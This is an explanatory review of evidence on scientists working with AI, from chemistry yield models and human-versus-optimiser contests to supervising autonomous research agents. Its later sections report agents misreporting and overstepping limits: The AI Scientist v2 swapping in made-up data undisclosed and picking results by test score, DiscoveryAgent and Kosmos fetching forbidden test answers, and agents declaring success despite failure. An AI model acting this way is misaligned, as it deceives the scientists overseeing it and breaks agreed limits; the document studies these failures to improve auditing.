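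Neither experiment involved scientists choosing materials or molecules, so the size of the effect in a discovery pipeline is uncertain. Scientists may have more time than a clinician working through cases, but nobody knows the right answer for a new compound, a difficulty clinicians usually don't face. An attribution that leaves out fluorine looks wrong because textbooks cover fluorine. For an unfamiliar material, a reviewer may have nothing to compare the explanation with, and will need to test the model instead.

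### Tests that a reviewer can run

The easiest test is to repeat Chuang and Keiser's control. The reviewer gives each molecule a random code, uses the same code wherever that molecule appears, and retrains the model on the codes. If accuracy barely changes, the original accuracy is no evidence that the model uses chemistry. The codes have to stay consistent, because fresh random numbers for every reaction would also hide which molecule is which, and almost any model could beat that control.

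The reviewer should then hold back whole ingredients, so that a model can't succeed just by recognizing ingredients from its training data. Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, used 1,075 reactions that combined 43 catalysts with 25 pairs of starting materials. They trained models on 384 reactions and tested them on the other 691. When they chose the test reactions at random, none of three kinds of chemical descriptor did significantly better than random numbers. When every test reaction contained at least one ingredient missing from training, all three did. For reactions in which every ingredient was new, the models that used random numbers failed completely.

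Doyle's group later adopted the stricter approach in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). They went back to the palladium data and left out one additive at a time, with all 180 of its reactions. Chemical features now beat random ones, but only by 2–6%, which the researchers consider too little to make the model more useful for prediction. On a second dataset, of 740 reactions that replace part of an alcohol with fluorine, all nine models did about equally well, including one with random features and one that simply averaged earlier yields. An explanation of the palladium model might therefore contain a little chemistry, but there is no good reason to interpret the fluorine models.

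A test that leaves out one molecule may still be too easy if close relatives remain in the training set, as the near-duplicates in the patent data show. Holding back a whole chemical family is safer and closer to how chemists want to use these models. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (2025) reports that the models still often fail on new combinations of ingredients and conditions.

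If a model passes, the reviewer can ask what else should be true if the explanation is right, and test that. Żurański and colleagues replaced the features of one ingredient at a time with random numbers and retrained the palladium model. Only replacing the additives' features made a significant difference. The most important of these described a single carbon atom, especially its NMR shift, a measure of the atom's magnetic surroundings. The predicted yield jumped when the shift exceeded 150 parts per million.

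The chemists noticed that additives below this value mostly had a hydrogen on that carbon, while those above it had something else there. They proposed that palladium reacts with the first kind and helps it rearrange into a compound that poisons the catalyst. In the laboratory, they found that palladium bound to one such additive, which did not rearrange without palladium even when they heated it. The product they expected from another additive severely inhibited the reaction.

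The researchers could not tell whether the bound palladium or the rearranged product did more of the damage, and they accept that chemists might have worked this out without a model. The NMR shift happened to mark the molecules with a hydrogen in the wrong place, but it doesn't poison anything itself. The chemists had to recognise which molecules it marked before they could design an experiment.

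## Do scientists and algorithms choose experiments better together than apart?

A few contests in chemistry have given people and algorithms the same number of experiments to see which would choose better. The algorithms mostly beat the people. In one contest, teams of a person and an algorithm beat both people and algorithms working alone, but there were only three teams. The chemists who worked out how additives poison a palladium catalyst showed that experts can make good use of a model, but their work doesn't show that experts would choose experiments better than an algorithm, or that a team would do better than either.

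### Two contests over one crystal

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow wanted to map which mixtures of ingredients produce crystals of a wheel-shaped molecule containing 120 molybdenum atoms and six cerium atoms. Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, gave each competitor the results of 89 earlier experiments. The competitor chose ten new mixtures, learned the next day which had produced crystals, and continued for ten rounds. A robot carried out every experiment.

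The competitors were an active-learning algorithm, two PhD students who knew this kind of chemistry, and a program that chose at random. The algorithm and the random program each ran twice. The researchers then trained a separate model on each competitor's data and measured how often it correctly predicted whether a mixture would crystallise. The score therefore reflects how informative the chosen experiments were.

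One student grew crystals in 47 of 100 experiments, far more than the other student (26) or the algorithm (27 and 32). That student took small steps away from mixtures known to work, which is a good way to get crystals but a poor way to find the boundary of the region where they form. The students also tended to abandon a direction after a few failures, while the algorithm jumped straight to the predicted boundary.

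In *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (2019), Duros, Grizou and colleagues tested teams of a person and an algorithm. In each round, the algorithm proposed 20 mixtures, the person picked ten for the robot to make, and the team discarded the rest.

| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Accuracy, 2017 paper | Accuracy, 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | – | 68.1% | 66.5% |
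| Random program | 2 | 68.7% | – |
| People | 2 | 77.1% | 66.3% |
| Algorithm | 2 | 82.4% | 71.8% |
| Person and algorithm together | 3 | – | 75.6% |

The two papers used different test data, so the teams' 75.6% does not show that they did worse than the algorithm, which scored 82.4% in 2017. On the 2019 test data, the teams' data led to about 38 more correct predictions out of 989 than the algorithm's data. The 100 experiments that people chose alone apparently did not improve the predictions.

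The figure of 989 equals the 89 starting experiments plus 100 from each of nine runs, so the test set seems to have included 300 mixtures chosen by teams but only 200 chosen by the algorithm. This would slightly favour models trained on team data. The solo runs also appear to be the 2017 runs, rescored. If so, the team runs did not take place at the same time as the solo runs.

Luck is another possible explanation. All three teams explored more widely than either run of the algorithm, but that would happen by chance one time in ten if the teams and the algorithm were equally good.

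The paper also doesn't report a control in which a program discards ten of the 20 proposals at random. A list of 20 may contain more variety than a list of ten, so some of the gain could come from the longer list. The team members did have chemical reasons for their choices. For example, too much reducing agent makes the reaction go too far for the wheel to form. But the three people reported following different rules, and the experiment can't show which ones helped.

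### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) ran a larger contest as an online game, described in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. The game used a palladium-catalysed reaction used in making a drug candidate. Players could vary the ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration, which gave 1,728 combinations. The researchers had already run all of them in the laboratory, so the game could return a measured yield for any choice.

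The 50 players included engineers and chemists from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and chemists, from graduate students to professors, at four American universities. They chose five experiments at a time, up to a total of 100, and were not supposed to look anything up. A Bayesian optimiser played the same game 50 times, starting each game with five random experiments.

The chemists did better than the optimiser in the first round, presumably because they knew some chemistry and the optimiser had no results to learn from yet. After the fifth round, the optimiser was ahead on average. It found the best yield in every game, usually within 50 experiments. Of the 50 chemists, 28 came within 1% of the best yield and 32 came within 5%.

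Many of the chemists stopped early because they thought they had found the best conditions, which complicates the comparison. Shields and colleagues therefore tested two extreme assumptions about them. The optimiser was clearly better if these chemists would never have improved, but there was no significant difference if they would all have reached 100% in their next round. The second assumption is far too generous to the chemists, so the optimiser was probably better, though by an uncertain amount. Stopping too soon is also a mistake that would leave a laboratory with worse conditions than it could have found.

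The three best combinations all used an unusual ligand called CgMe-PPh. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may have favoured ligands familiar from similar reactions. This kind of habit can also narrow a search when chemists set its constraints.

The researchers also tried a simple form of teamwork by starting the optimiser from the chemists' first five choices instead of random ones. This improved the early results but hardly changed the rest of the search. The average best yields differed significantly only in rounds 1, 8 and 9. On this problem, the optimiser could make up for not having the chemists' knowledge by running a few dozen experiments. That knowledge would be more useful if each experiment took a month.

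One of the two referees strongly criticized the first draft, according to the published *Peer Review File* (2021). The referee objected that players started from different experiments, so some may have had more useful early results than others. They also pointed out that the search space was small and that experts had selected its ingredients and temperatures. The second referee recommended publication and praised the game as a creative test.

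The objection about the search space matters most for teamwork. Experts had already reduced a huge number of possible conditions to 1,728, and this list included an excellent answer. The game tested who could search the list faster, and neither side could add to it. Shields made a similar distinction in Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021), saying that "within a space" the optimiser isn't held back by a chemist's biases, but that there will always be cases where human expertise is valuable.

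### Later contests

Newer comparisons also tend to favour software, though they are less fair. *A multi objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization* describes an optimiser that sought to improve both a reaction's yield and its selectivity for one of two mirror-image products. It surpassed earlier human-led searches within 15 experiments for one starting material and 24 for another. But the results of those earlier searches may have helped the researchers choose which conditions to include.

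*Discovery of TYR inhibitors from de novo molecular generation* reports parallel efforts by AI and by chemists to improve drug candidates that block an enzyme that helps make skin pigment. The AI-led effort produced a compound 20 times as potent as its starting point. It also produced many molecules that the researchers had to discard because they were hard to make or had unsuitable properties.

Language models could provide the advantage that chemists had in the first round of the Princeton game, because they have been trained on a lot of published chemistry. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) compared them with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions. It recommends language models for choosing among many ingredients with few experiments, and Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings, several goals at once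 or unfamiliar chemistry. The language models may have succeeded partly because their training data included results for the same or similar reactions. The researchers also released Iron Mind, a platform on which people, language models and ordinary algorithms can attempt the same problems.

### A study that should not count as evidence

A much larger study that often comes up in this literature seems to settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed to describe 1,018 scientists at a large American company who were given, at randomly chosen times, an AI tool for discovering materials. Its best-known claims are that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that the best scientists gained most because they could recognise the tool's good suggestions.

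The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Toner-Rodgers had been a PhD student, disavowed the paper on 16 May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university states it has no confidence in the source or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings.

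The figures are therefore not evidence for or against teamwork. It is still plausible that better scientists make better use of suggestions, but that claim needs other evidence.

### Why different mistakes help

Two judges can do better than one because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a chemist and an algorithm each estimate a recipe's yield, and neither is consistently too high or too low. Their errors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and a correlation of $\rho$. If they average their estimates, the variance of the error is

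$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls to $0.6\sigma^2$, so the typical error shrinks by about 23%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to $0.95\sigma^2$, and the typical error shrinks by less than 3%. A chemist and a model that learned from the same papers could easily be closer to the second case.

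Correlation matters even more when one judge is worse than the other. If the weaker judge's typical error is $k$ times as large, a simple average beats the better judge only when

$$k^2 + 2\rho k < 3$$

When the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.2, the weaker judge's typical error can be up to 54% larger than the stronger judge's, and their average will still be more accurate than the stronger judge alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about 5%. Giving the weaker judge less weight would help, but the team would have to know which judge is weaker and by how much.

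People can also lose accuracy by counting the same information twice. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being good, or odds of 1 to 4, and approval from either the model or the chemist would multiply those odds by 4. One approval raises the chance to 50%. A second raises it to 80% if the two have independent reasons, but adds nothing if both rely on the same published result.

In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists wrongly treated an AI system's predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, and also gave the predictions too little weight. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues avoided both problems by using a formula to combine diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, largely because people and models tended to miss different cases.

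A contest from September 2026 shows how harmful similar errors can be. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from a range of disciplines and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the data, and 0 meant no better than chance.

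For single features linked to racial inequality, the average person scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416. When the researchers pooled the predictions within each group, the people's score rose to 0.584 and the models' only to 0.475. The people's predictions varied more, so more of their errors cancelled out. Their advantage remained when the researchers compared groups of equal size.

Variety did not make up for weak individual predictions, however. In predicting which pairs of features mattered, the average model scored 0.400 for racial inequality and the average person scored 0.128. Pooling people's predictions raised their score to 0.348. The models' pooled score was higher, at 0.528, but the difference was not statistically significant.

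### What 106 experiments found

Teams of people and AI usually haven't beaten both people alone and AI alone, even though combining judgements can help a lot. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

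The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
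| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. A study that compares assisted people only with unassisted people cannot show this. *Beyond “AI Helps Humans”* (2026) gives a medical example in which clinicians with a model beat clinicians without one but did not beat the model alone.

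In one experiment in the collection, people and an AI together did better than the AI alone only on the task that people were better at. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement was important because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

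The average of −0.23 probably makes the teams look slightly worse than they are, because each team was compared with the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be an overestimate (the winner's curse). This bias could hardly explain gaps as large as the one for hotel reviews, though.

The results also varied widely between tasks. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people chose from fixed options ($g$ = −0.27). They did somewhat better than that partner when people created something, such as a text or an image ($g$ = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

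### Learning when to trust the algorithm

People can't learn when to trust an algorithm if they never find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

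The combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone when participants got feedback ($g$ = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger in studies that explained the AI's predictions (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). This fits earlier evidence that explanations alone seldom help people catch a model's mistakes.

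None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else about the ten papers could be responsible. The 0.30 figure is also based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Scientists who choose experiments do get feedback, so there is more reason for hope about them than about the typical participant in these studies. The Glasgow teams learned every day which of their mixtures had crystallised, but they never saw results for the ten they discarded, so a person who kept rejecting good mixtures would not have found out. Feedback is also slower and less reliable in much of materials science, where a synthesis can take weeks and a failed one is often ambiguous. According to Berger and colleagues, people learn poorly under such conditions.

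### How far the other results carry over to choosing experiments

In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, people made a single decision about a case with a known answer. Reviewing a proposed candidate is similar, since the scientist sees a prediction and accepts or rejects it. The meta-analysis is therefore reasonable evidence that if the model is better than the reviewer, letting the reviewer overrule it freely will probably make the results worse.

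The Glasgow teams don't fit this pattern, because they beat the algorithm even though it was better than the people. This may have been luck. It may also have helped that the people could only choose among mixtures the algorithm already rated as useful, which limited the harm they could do. Results in the meta-analysis varied enough that some exceptions are likely.

A scientist and an algorithm don't have to agree when they choose a batch of experiments, as they would for a single decision. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a day, the algorithm could choose eight and the chemist two. If the chemist's choices are useless, the laboratory loses 20% of that day's capacity but still gets all the information from the other eight. If they reveal a promising area that the algorithm had not been exploring, the algorithm can use those results in the next round. Averaging the two sets of preferences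 could remove the chemist's most unusual ideas, which are the ones the algorithm is least likely to produce by itself.

The best way to split choices between chemists and an optimiser probably changes during a search. In the Princeton game, the chemists were better in the first round and the optimiser was better after the fifth, so it would have made sense to give the chemists more of the early choices. The optimiser caught up quickly, so the size of the gain depends on how much each experiment costs. A chemist might contribute more by adding a ligand or solvent that wasn't on the list, but none of these contests let the players do that.

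## Can scientists supervise AI agents that run the whole study?

In the contests between people and algorithms, someone had already chosen the question and listed the possible experiments. Research agents can make those decisions too. Given a topic, they propose hypotheses, write and run the code, interpret the results and draft a paper. A supervisor must look for many more kinds of mistakes, and may see only the finished paper. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from computational studies, because software can carry out every step of such a study.

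### Seven levels of intervention

Liu, Qiu and colleagues published the most direct test in May 2026. *AutoResearchClaw* describes a pipeline that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics at seven levels of intervention. Each paper got a score from 1 to 10, with 5 or higher counted as acceptable.

| Level | Where guidance entered | Valid papers | Average score | Acceptable papers, out of 10 topics |
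|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Early only | Literature, hypothesis, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late only | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Targeted | All six of the early and late points | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Three checkpoints | Literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
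| Every stage | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The paper's headline acceptance rate for targeted guidance is 87.5%, but this excludes the two topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, the rate is 70%.

Early guidance made the experiments feasible, for example by cutting one plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims consistent with its measurements, but it couldn't supply results that the experiments hadn't produced. Most of the invalid runs ended because the pipeline does not draft a paper without usable results.

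One topic was a comparison of cross-validation methods, which estimate how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the old data. Under full autonomy, all eight methods produced an error of zero. One of the pipeline's checks flagged this, but the run continued. Another check, designed to catch invented numbers, let the zeros through because the program had actually measured them. The resulting paper therefore could not show which method was better. With targeted guidance to confirm that the methods gave different results, the pipeline produced a usable comparison.

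### Was targeted guidance really better?

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input consistently beats both full autonomy and step-by-step approval. Their evidence is fairly good for the comparison with full autonomy but weak for the comparison with step-by-step approval.

Scripted interventions stood in for people during the runs, and each level of oversight received the same guidance at the stages it covered. Approval at every stage should therefore have included nearly everything in the targeted version, plus routine approvals elsewhere. The main reasons to expect constant approval to work badly with real scientists are that they get tired and approve things to save time, and a script does neither. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise. But the targeted version also had extra pauses when the pipeline was uncertain, and the paper gives the number of interventions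 in that version as 6 in one place and 19 in another.

The difference could also be luck. If targeted guidance and approval at every stage were equally good, a gap at least as large as seven acceptable papers to five would appear about 65% of the time. If targeted guidance and full autonomy were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed seven to two would appear about 7% of the time. The average scores differ more, but they leave out topics without a valid paper. Counting each missing paper as a 1, the lowest possible score, would shrink targeted guidance's lead over approval at every stage from 2.1 points to 0.8.

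It is unclear who scored the papers. In the cross-validation example, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the pipeline's own quality check. At several levels, including the targeted one, that check also received guidance, so the script could have influenced the score as well as the paper. The guidance for that topic warned against the same failure that occurred under full autonomy. If whoever wrote it had already seen the failure, they had an advantage that a scientist supervising a new study would lack.

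A separate test on 25 topics had a clearer scoring procedure, in which two AI reviewers independently graded the code and results. Targeted guidance raised the average score modestly, from 0.596 to 0.648 out of 1, mostly through better analysis of the results. The test covered only the experiments, not the finished papers.

Rerunning the autonomous pipeline is a cheap alternative to human guidance. When Liu and colleagues ran it three times on each topic and kept the best paper, the average score was 5.62, higher than a single run at any level of guidance except the targeted one. Picking the highest of three noisy scores exaggerates the improvement, and only three of the ten papers were acceptable. But each run cost only about $3–15 in language-model fees, so a fair test of human guidance should let the autonomous version spend as much on reruns as the guidance costs.

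A paper can also score higher without being more reliable. When the team removed the checks on reported numbers, the number of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Some flaws are almost impossible to find in a finished paper. Researchers showed this by giving two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented classification task. They deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no valid method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Yet three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported an accuracy of 100%. The system had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or made-up set, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

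The researchers also examined how the systems choose which result to report. They offered each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. Choosing by test score makes the reported performance too optimistic, but the paper the system writes shows only the chosen experiment.

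A language model then looked for four kinds of flaw, with 200 cases of each kind. Half the cases contained the flaw.

| Measure | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Correct overall | 51% | 74% |

With only the paper, the auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped a great deal, but false alarms would still be a burden in practice. If one project in ten had a particular flaw, only about 22% of the projects the model flagged would have it. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably use the logs better, but even a current model could not find evidence that the paper leaves out.

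One small trial of this kind has involved people. Queen and colleagues, who developed DiscoveryAgent, took a paper on one of the agent's studies and planted errors that misreported the results. They gave eight reviewers an hour each to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved record of the study and an AI audit agent that could search it and answer questions.

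The reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, and those without it found 0.25. This is a large difference even for eight people, but the assisted group also had a fuller record, so the trial can't show whether the record would help someone without the agent. Of the 33 problems the assisted group reported, 19 did not match a planted error. Some of these may have been real problems and others false alarms, and a research team would have to check them all. In one session, the audit agent claimed to have found a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer challenged it by pointing to a figure.

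How the record is organised also matters. Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent study and asked an AI auditor to find them. The auditor scored 0.965 on F1 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 is a measure out of 1 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Auditors did less well with the records of two other agents. For one of those agents, the altered report no longer warned that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was spread across several experiments.

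### When the record contains the same mistake

Planted errors of this kind are easier to find than many real ones because they make the report differ from the record. If an agent makes a mistake during the study, the report and the record will usually match.

DiscoveryAgent and a computational biologist studied how genes in immune cells affect one another. At one point the agent had to identify paralogs, genes that arose by duplication from the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" became part of one family. Those letters mark molecules found on the surface of cells, and many of these molecules are unrelated. The code ran normally, but the grouping undermined that round's conclusion, and only a later audit revealed the mistake. A biologist would probably have recognised the problem immediately, but only if they had asked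 how the agent defined the groups.

An audit also weakened one of the study's more attractive findings. The agent had reported that "relay genes", which respond to many other genes and influence many, were especially likely to be possible drug targets. But scientists have studied some genes much more than others, and well-studied genes have more recorded uses, which the original analysis did not account for. Once the team corrected for this, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

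Good records can make mistakes easier to fix, as well as easier to find. In a separate project on protein mutations, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The team identified the round when this happened and restored the saved state from just before it, so they did not have to discard the earlier rounds. They then continued with stricter limits on internet access.

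Queen and colleagues also compared a version of that project steered by a scientist with an autonomous one. The steered version's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, against 0.531 for the autonomous version, and were better on 134 of 217 datasets. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and it comes from only one steered project. The researchers caution that they cannot attribute that project's lead over autonomous agents to steering alone, because the models and budgets also differed.

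### Asking another agent to repeat the work

A supervisor who doubts a result could ask a second agent to reproduce it. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works using AutoMat, a set of 85 claims from ten papers. Experts turned guidance from the papers' authors into step-by-step procedures for reproducing each result, which the agents could not see.

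The best of five agents, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, reproduced 53% of the claims, and the worst reproduced 23%. Success depended heavily on what the agents received:

| Type of task | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Work mainly from the paper's description | Near zero for every agent except the best |
| Run or adapt the original code, models or data | 37–71% |
| Interpret finished simulation results | 36–45% |

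The agents usually failed because they did not complete the procedure or used a different method. One agent matched the published number almost exactly but had calculated it from the wrong subset of the data. Someone comparing only the two numbers would have counted this as a success.

A language model graded the attempts using the experts' procedures. On a sample of 40, its score on a five-point scale was within one point of an expert's 80% of the time. This is good enough for comparing agents, but one point can be the difference between success and failure on a particular claim.

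At these rates, a failed reproduction is only weak evidence that the original claim is wrong. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and an agent reproduces 53% of true claims and never reproduces a false one. After a failed attempt, the claim still has a 65% chance of being true. The benchmark can't measure how often agents would confirm a false claim, because it includes only claims that the experts considered reproducible.

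These models date from early 2026, and current ones are considerably more capable. They should complete more of the procedures, but they still can't read a setting that a paper doesn't report. Huang and colleagues found that agents that understood a claim still often failed to recover the details needed to run the calculation. Publishing code and data is therefore a simple way to make agents' work easier to supervise.

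### Storing a researcher's judgement in software

Software could also stand in for the supervisor when an agent decides what to try next. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a profile of one researcher's scientific taste, including what that person considers worth knowing and what kinds of evidence persuade them. Agents consulted the profile while searching for better ways to steer a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. The team ran the same research loop with and without the profile.

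Before each experiment, both versions had to write down a prediction and the result that would count against it, and they could not change either afterwards. Each version rejected about three quarters of its hypotheses. In the version without the profile, one change improved the robot's score by 2.6 points, but the loop recorded it as a failure because the prediction had required at least 3. Fixing the standard in advance kept the loop from redefining success, without anyone having to watch it run.

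The profile did not clearly improve the scores. The best controller trained without it scored 90.96 out of 100, while the best one trained with it scored 88.48. The version with the profile reached 92.43 by adding a safety filter to a controller it had already trained. That score is probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of five filter settings using the same conditions on which they reported it.

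The profile did change what the agents tried. In five experiments with it, they tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, which they did in none of the 34 experiments without it. The profile also helped agents on separate lines of research share what they had learned. Without it, agents on about seven lines independently worked out that the example movements used for training never included a sidestep before one of them acted on this.

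A different researcher ran each version, so some of these differences may come from the operators. The loop's instructions and scoring already reflected much of the researcher's taste, which would make the profile's contribution look smaller. A stored profile can also only apply judgements that someone has already made. Zhang and colleagues report that the ideas the profile rated most highly led to the most expensive failures of the project.

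### More papers than anyone can read

Even a good supervisor may not have time to review every paper an AI system produces. A system called FARS, which started running in February 2026, produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. At that rate, it would produce about 67 papers a week. If a careful review took three hours, reviewing them all would take five people working full time.

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, propose visual tools for deciding which papers to read. The tools map papers by topic, estimate how novel each one is, and show the score an automated reviewer gave it and the weaknesses it found. A supervisor can look for problems that recur across the collection, such as weak comparisons with existing methods or too little statistical testing, and then choose individual papers to examine. Recurring problems are especially useful to find because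 fixing the system once could improve every later paper.

The scores are less helpful for choosing papers. Among the first 103 papers, 75.7% scored between 5 and 6 out of 10, so small differences would decide most of the ranking. Pal and Mueller state that their system doesn't check whether claims are true. If the automated reviewer relied on the papers alone, it would have missed most hidden flaws, and a paper with invented results might rank higher because of them.

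A team that uses such a ranking should therefore also read a few randomly chosen papers, with their logs and code, to see how often serious problems get past the automated reviewer. The most novel or highest-scoring papers are unusual, so reading only those would not show the overall rate.

### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

Human review is a low standard for AI reviewers to beat. In trials at medical journals, human reviewers typically found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript. Most of those reviewers had only the manuscript. When the code is also available, AI reviewers have an advantage because they can read thousands of lines quickly.

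In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code. One wrote that an AI reviewer had found a bias in a calculation that nobody could have found from the manuscript. Another thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI reviewers were better only at checking code. These are individual comments rather than error rates, but they suggest that human and AI reviewers could usefully divide the work.

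Tests with planted errors show more exactly how well AI reviewers work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a benchmark with 65 defects planted in scientific code and 69 changes with no planted defect. The eight models compared named the actual defect in 295 of their 308 rejections of defective code, so they were rarely right by accident. But models that caught more defects also tended to reject more of the changes with no planted defect. Most of these 113 false rejections pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests. A team choosing a reviewing model has to weigh missed defects against false alarms, as it would when deciding whether a human review is worthwhile.

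Using several AI reviewers helps only if they miss different things. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test in which models from two families examined 81 faulty pieces of scientific code. All sixteen readings missed 7 of the faults in one version of the test and 19 in the other. For most of these, the study's two raters both judged that the written instructions didn't determine what the code should do. In those cases, another reading of the same instructions would be unlikely to help, because someone has to know or find out what the scientist intended.

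Results on neat test cases can also overstate how well a checker works on real research code. A checker called *scicode-lint* (2026) was 97.7% accurate on files written to test it but only 62% accurate on code from published papers. Its warnings about how researchers had trained their models were right 11% of the time, so a scientist who followed them up might soon start ignoring them.

### Are agents ready to work alone?

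Bisht and colleagues, whose experiment found that leading models converge on similar hypotheses, argue that current agents are not built for autonomous discovery. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to take four research ideas from conception to publication with as little human help as possible. Three failed, and the fourth appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI agents. Recurring problems included agents declaring success despite obvious failure and drifting from the original plan when it became difficult to carry out.

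Agents that run the whole study have also produced good results. In 2025 the developers of The AI Scientist v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. DiscoveryAgent, running without a scientist's steering, built a classifier for variable stars with a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model based on expert-designed features. Balanced accuracy gives rare types of star the same weight as common ones. The agent had no access to the test data.

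These results are different kinds of evidence. Acceptance at a workshop means that reviewers liked a paper, but reviewers who see only the paper can miss flaws that are visible in the logs. The star classifier had to predict labels it had never seen, so its score doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent described its work. Agents can reasonably have more freedom when a test like this exists and they can't access the answers. The second condition is essential. DiscoveryAgent downloaded forbidden test data in one project, and Queen and colleagues had to exclude a competing system, Kosmos, from the same comparison because it retrieved the answers from the internet.

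The sceptics' examples are also quickly becoming outdated. Agents that lost track of a plan in 2025 used much weaker models than those available now, and many of their failures came from not finishing the work. Better models should need less help with finishing, but it is less certain that they will need less help choosing a question or interpreting the results, because many studies have no known right answers to test them against.

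An economist used DiscoveryAgent to study the cost of home insurance in Florida. The survey data could show that premiums had risen and that they took a larger share of income from poorer households, but not why. The agent kept trying to draw conclusions about causes, which the data could not justify even if all its calculations were right, so the economist had to correct it repeatedly between rounds.
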